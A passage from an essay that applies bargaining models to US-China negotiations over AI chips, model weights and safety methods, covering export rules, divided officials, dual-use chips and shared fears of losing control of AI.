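Some people argue for selling chips on the opposite ground, that China will get the capability anyway. Trump said that if the United States refuses to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Bas and Coe's model supports this argument in general terms, since an advantage is worth less to keep if it will soon disappear. But if Chinese chipmakers are as far behind as Bessent thinks, the advantage will last for years, and giving it up for little in return makes little sense. The case for sharing therefore depends a good deal on whether Trump or Bessent is right about China's chip industry.

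Chinese sceptics also include Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, who thinks that the United States wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while it keeps its technological lead. That accurately describes American policy in November 2026, when Trump announced joint guardrails in the same week that his administration reduced Chinese access to computing time. If the Chinese government accepted such terms, it would be promising restraint and getting very little in return.

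These objections are strongest against handing over current model weights or a large stock of chips, because a mistake would be permanent. Exchanging testing methods is far less risky, and either side could stop after the first disappointment.

### Where the bargaining models fit poorly

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a state as one decision-maker that owns its weapons, but private companies own most of the chips and leading models in the United States. The American government approved H200 sales to ten buyers, but Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. An American president who promised chips to China would need Nvidia to deliver them, and one who promised to withhold model weights would need every American developer to keep them secret. A single company could transfer its model to China without any negotiation by publishing the weights.

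The governments are divided too. KJZZ reports that Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, yet it announced that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Powell's model of factions fits this case better than the simpler versions do. Chinese negotiators have to consider both what the United States wants and which officials will control chip exports next year.

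The military value of what the two countries might share is also much less certain than that of a ridge. The same 10,000 chips could recommend videos or search for weaknesses in a rival's power grid. BIS tries to separate these uses by exempting commercial recommendation systems from the American rule, but the same chips can run either kind of software. Neither government can say by how many percentage points such a transfer would change its chance of winning a war. A cautious government will assume the worst and refuse transfers that would have been safe. One that is eager for a trade deal may approve transfers that are unsafe, and the H20 decision of 2025 suggests that this is a real danger.

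Another assumption in the models is that each state fears the other most. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent says the talks could address the dangers of uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi asked Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control. If both leaders feared these dangers more than each other, sharing safety methods would directly benefit the state that shared them, and that state would have no reason to stop once its rival had signed.

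The actions of the US and Chinese governments suggest that rivalry still comes first. Fear of losing control of AI also makes some transfers look worse. A rival that receives model weights may break its word, which is the usual commitment problem. But even a rival that keeps every promise could have the weights stolen or lose control of the model.
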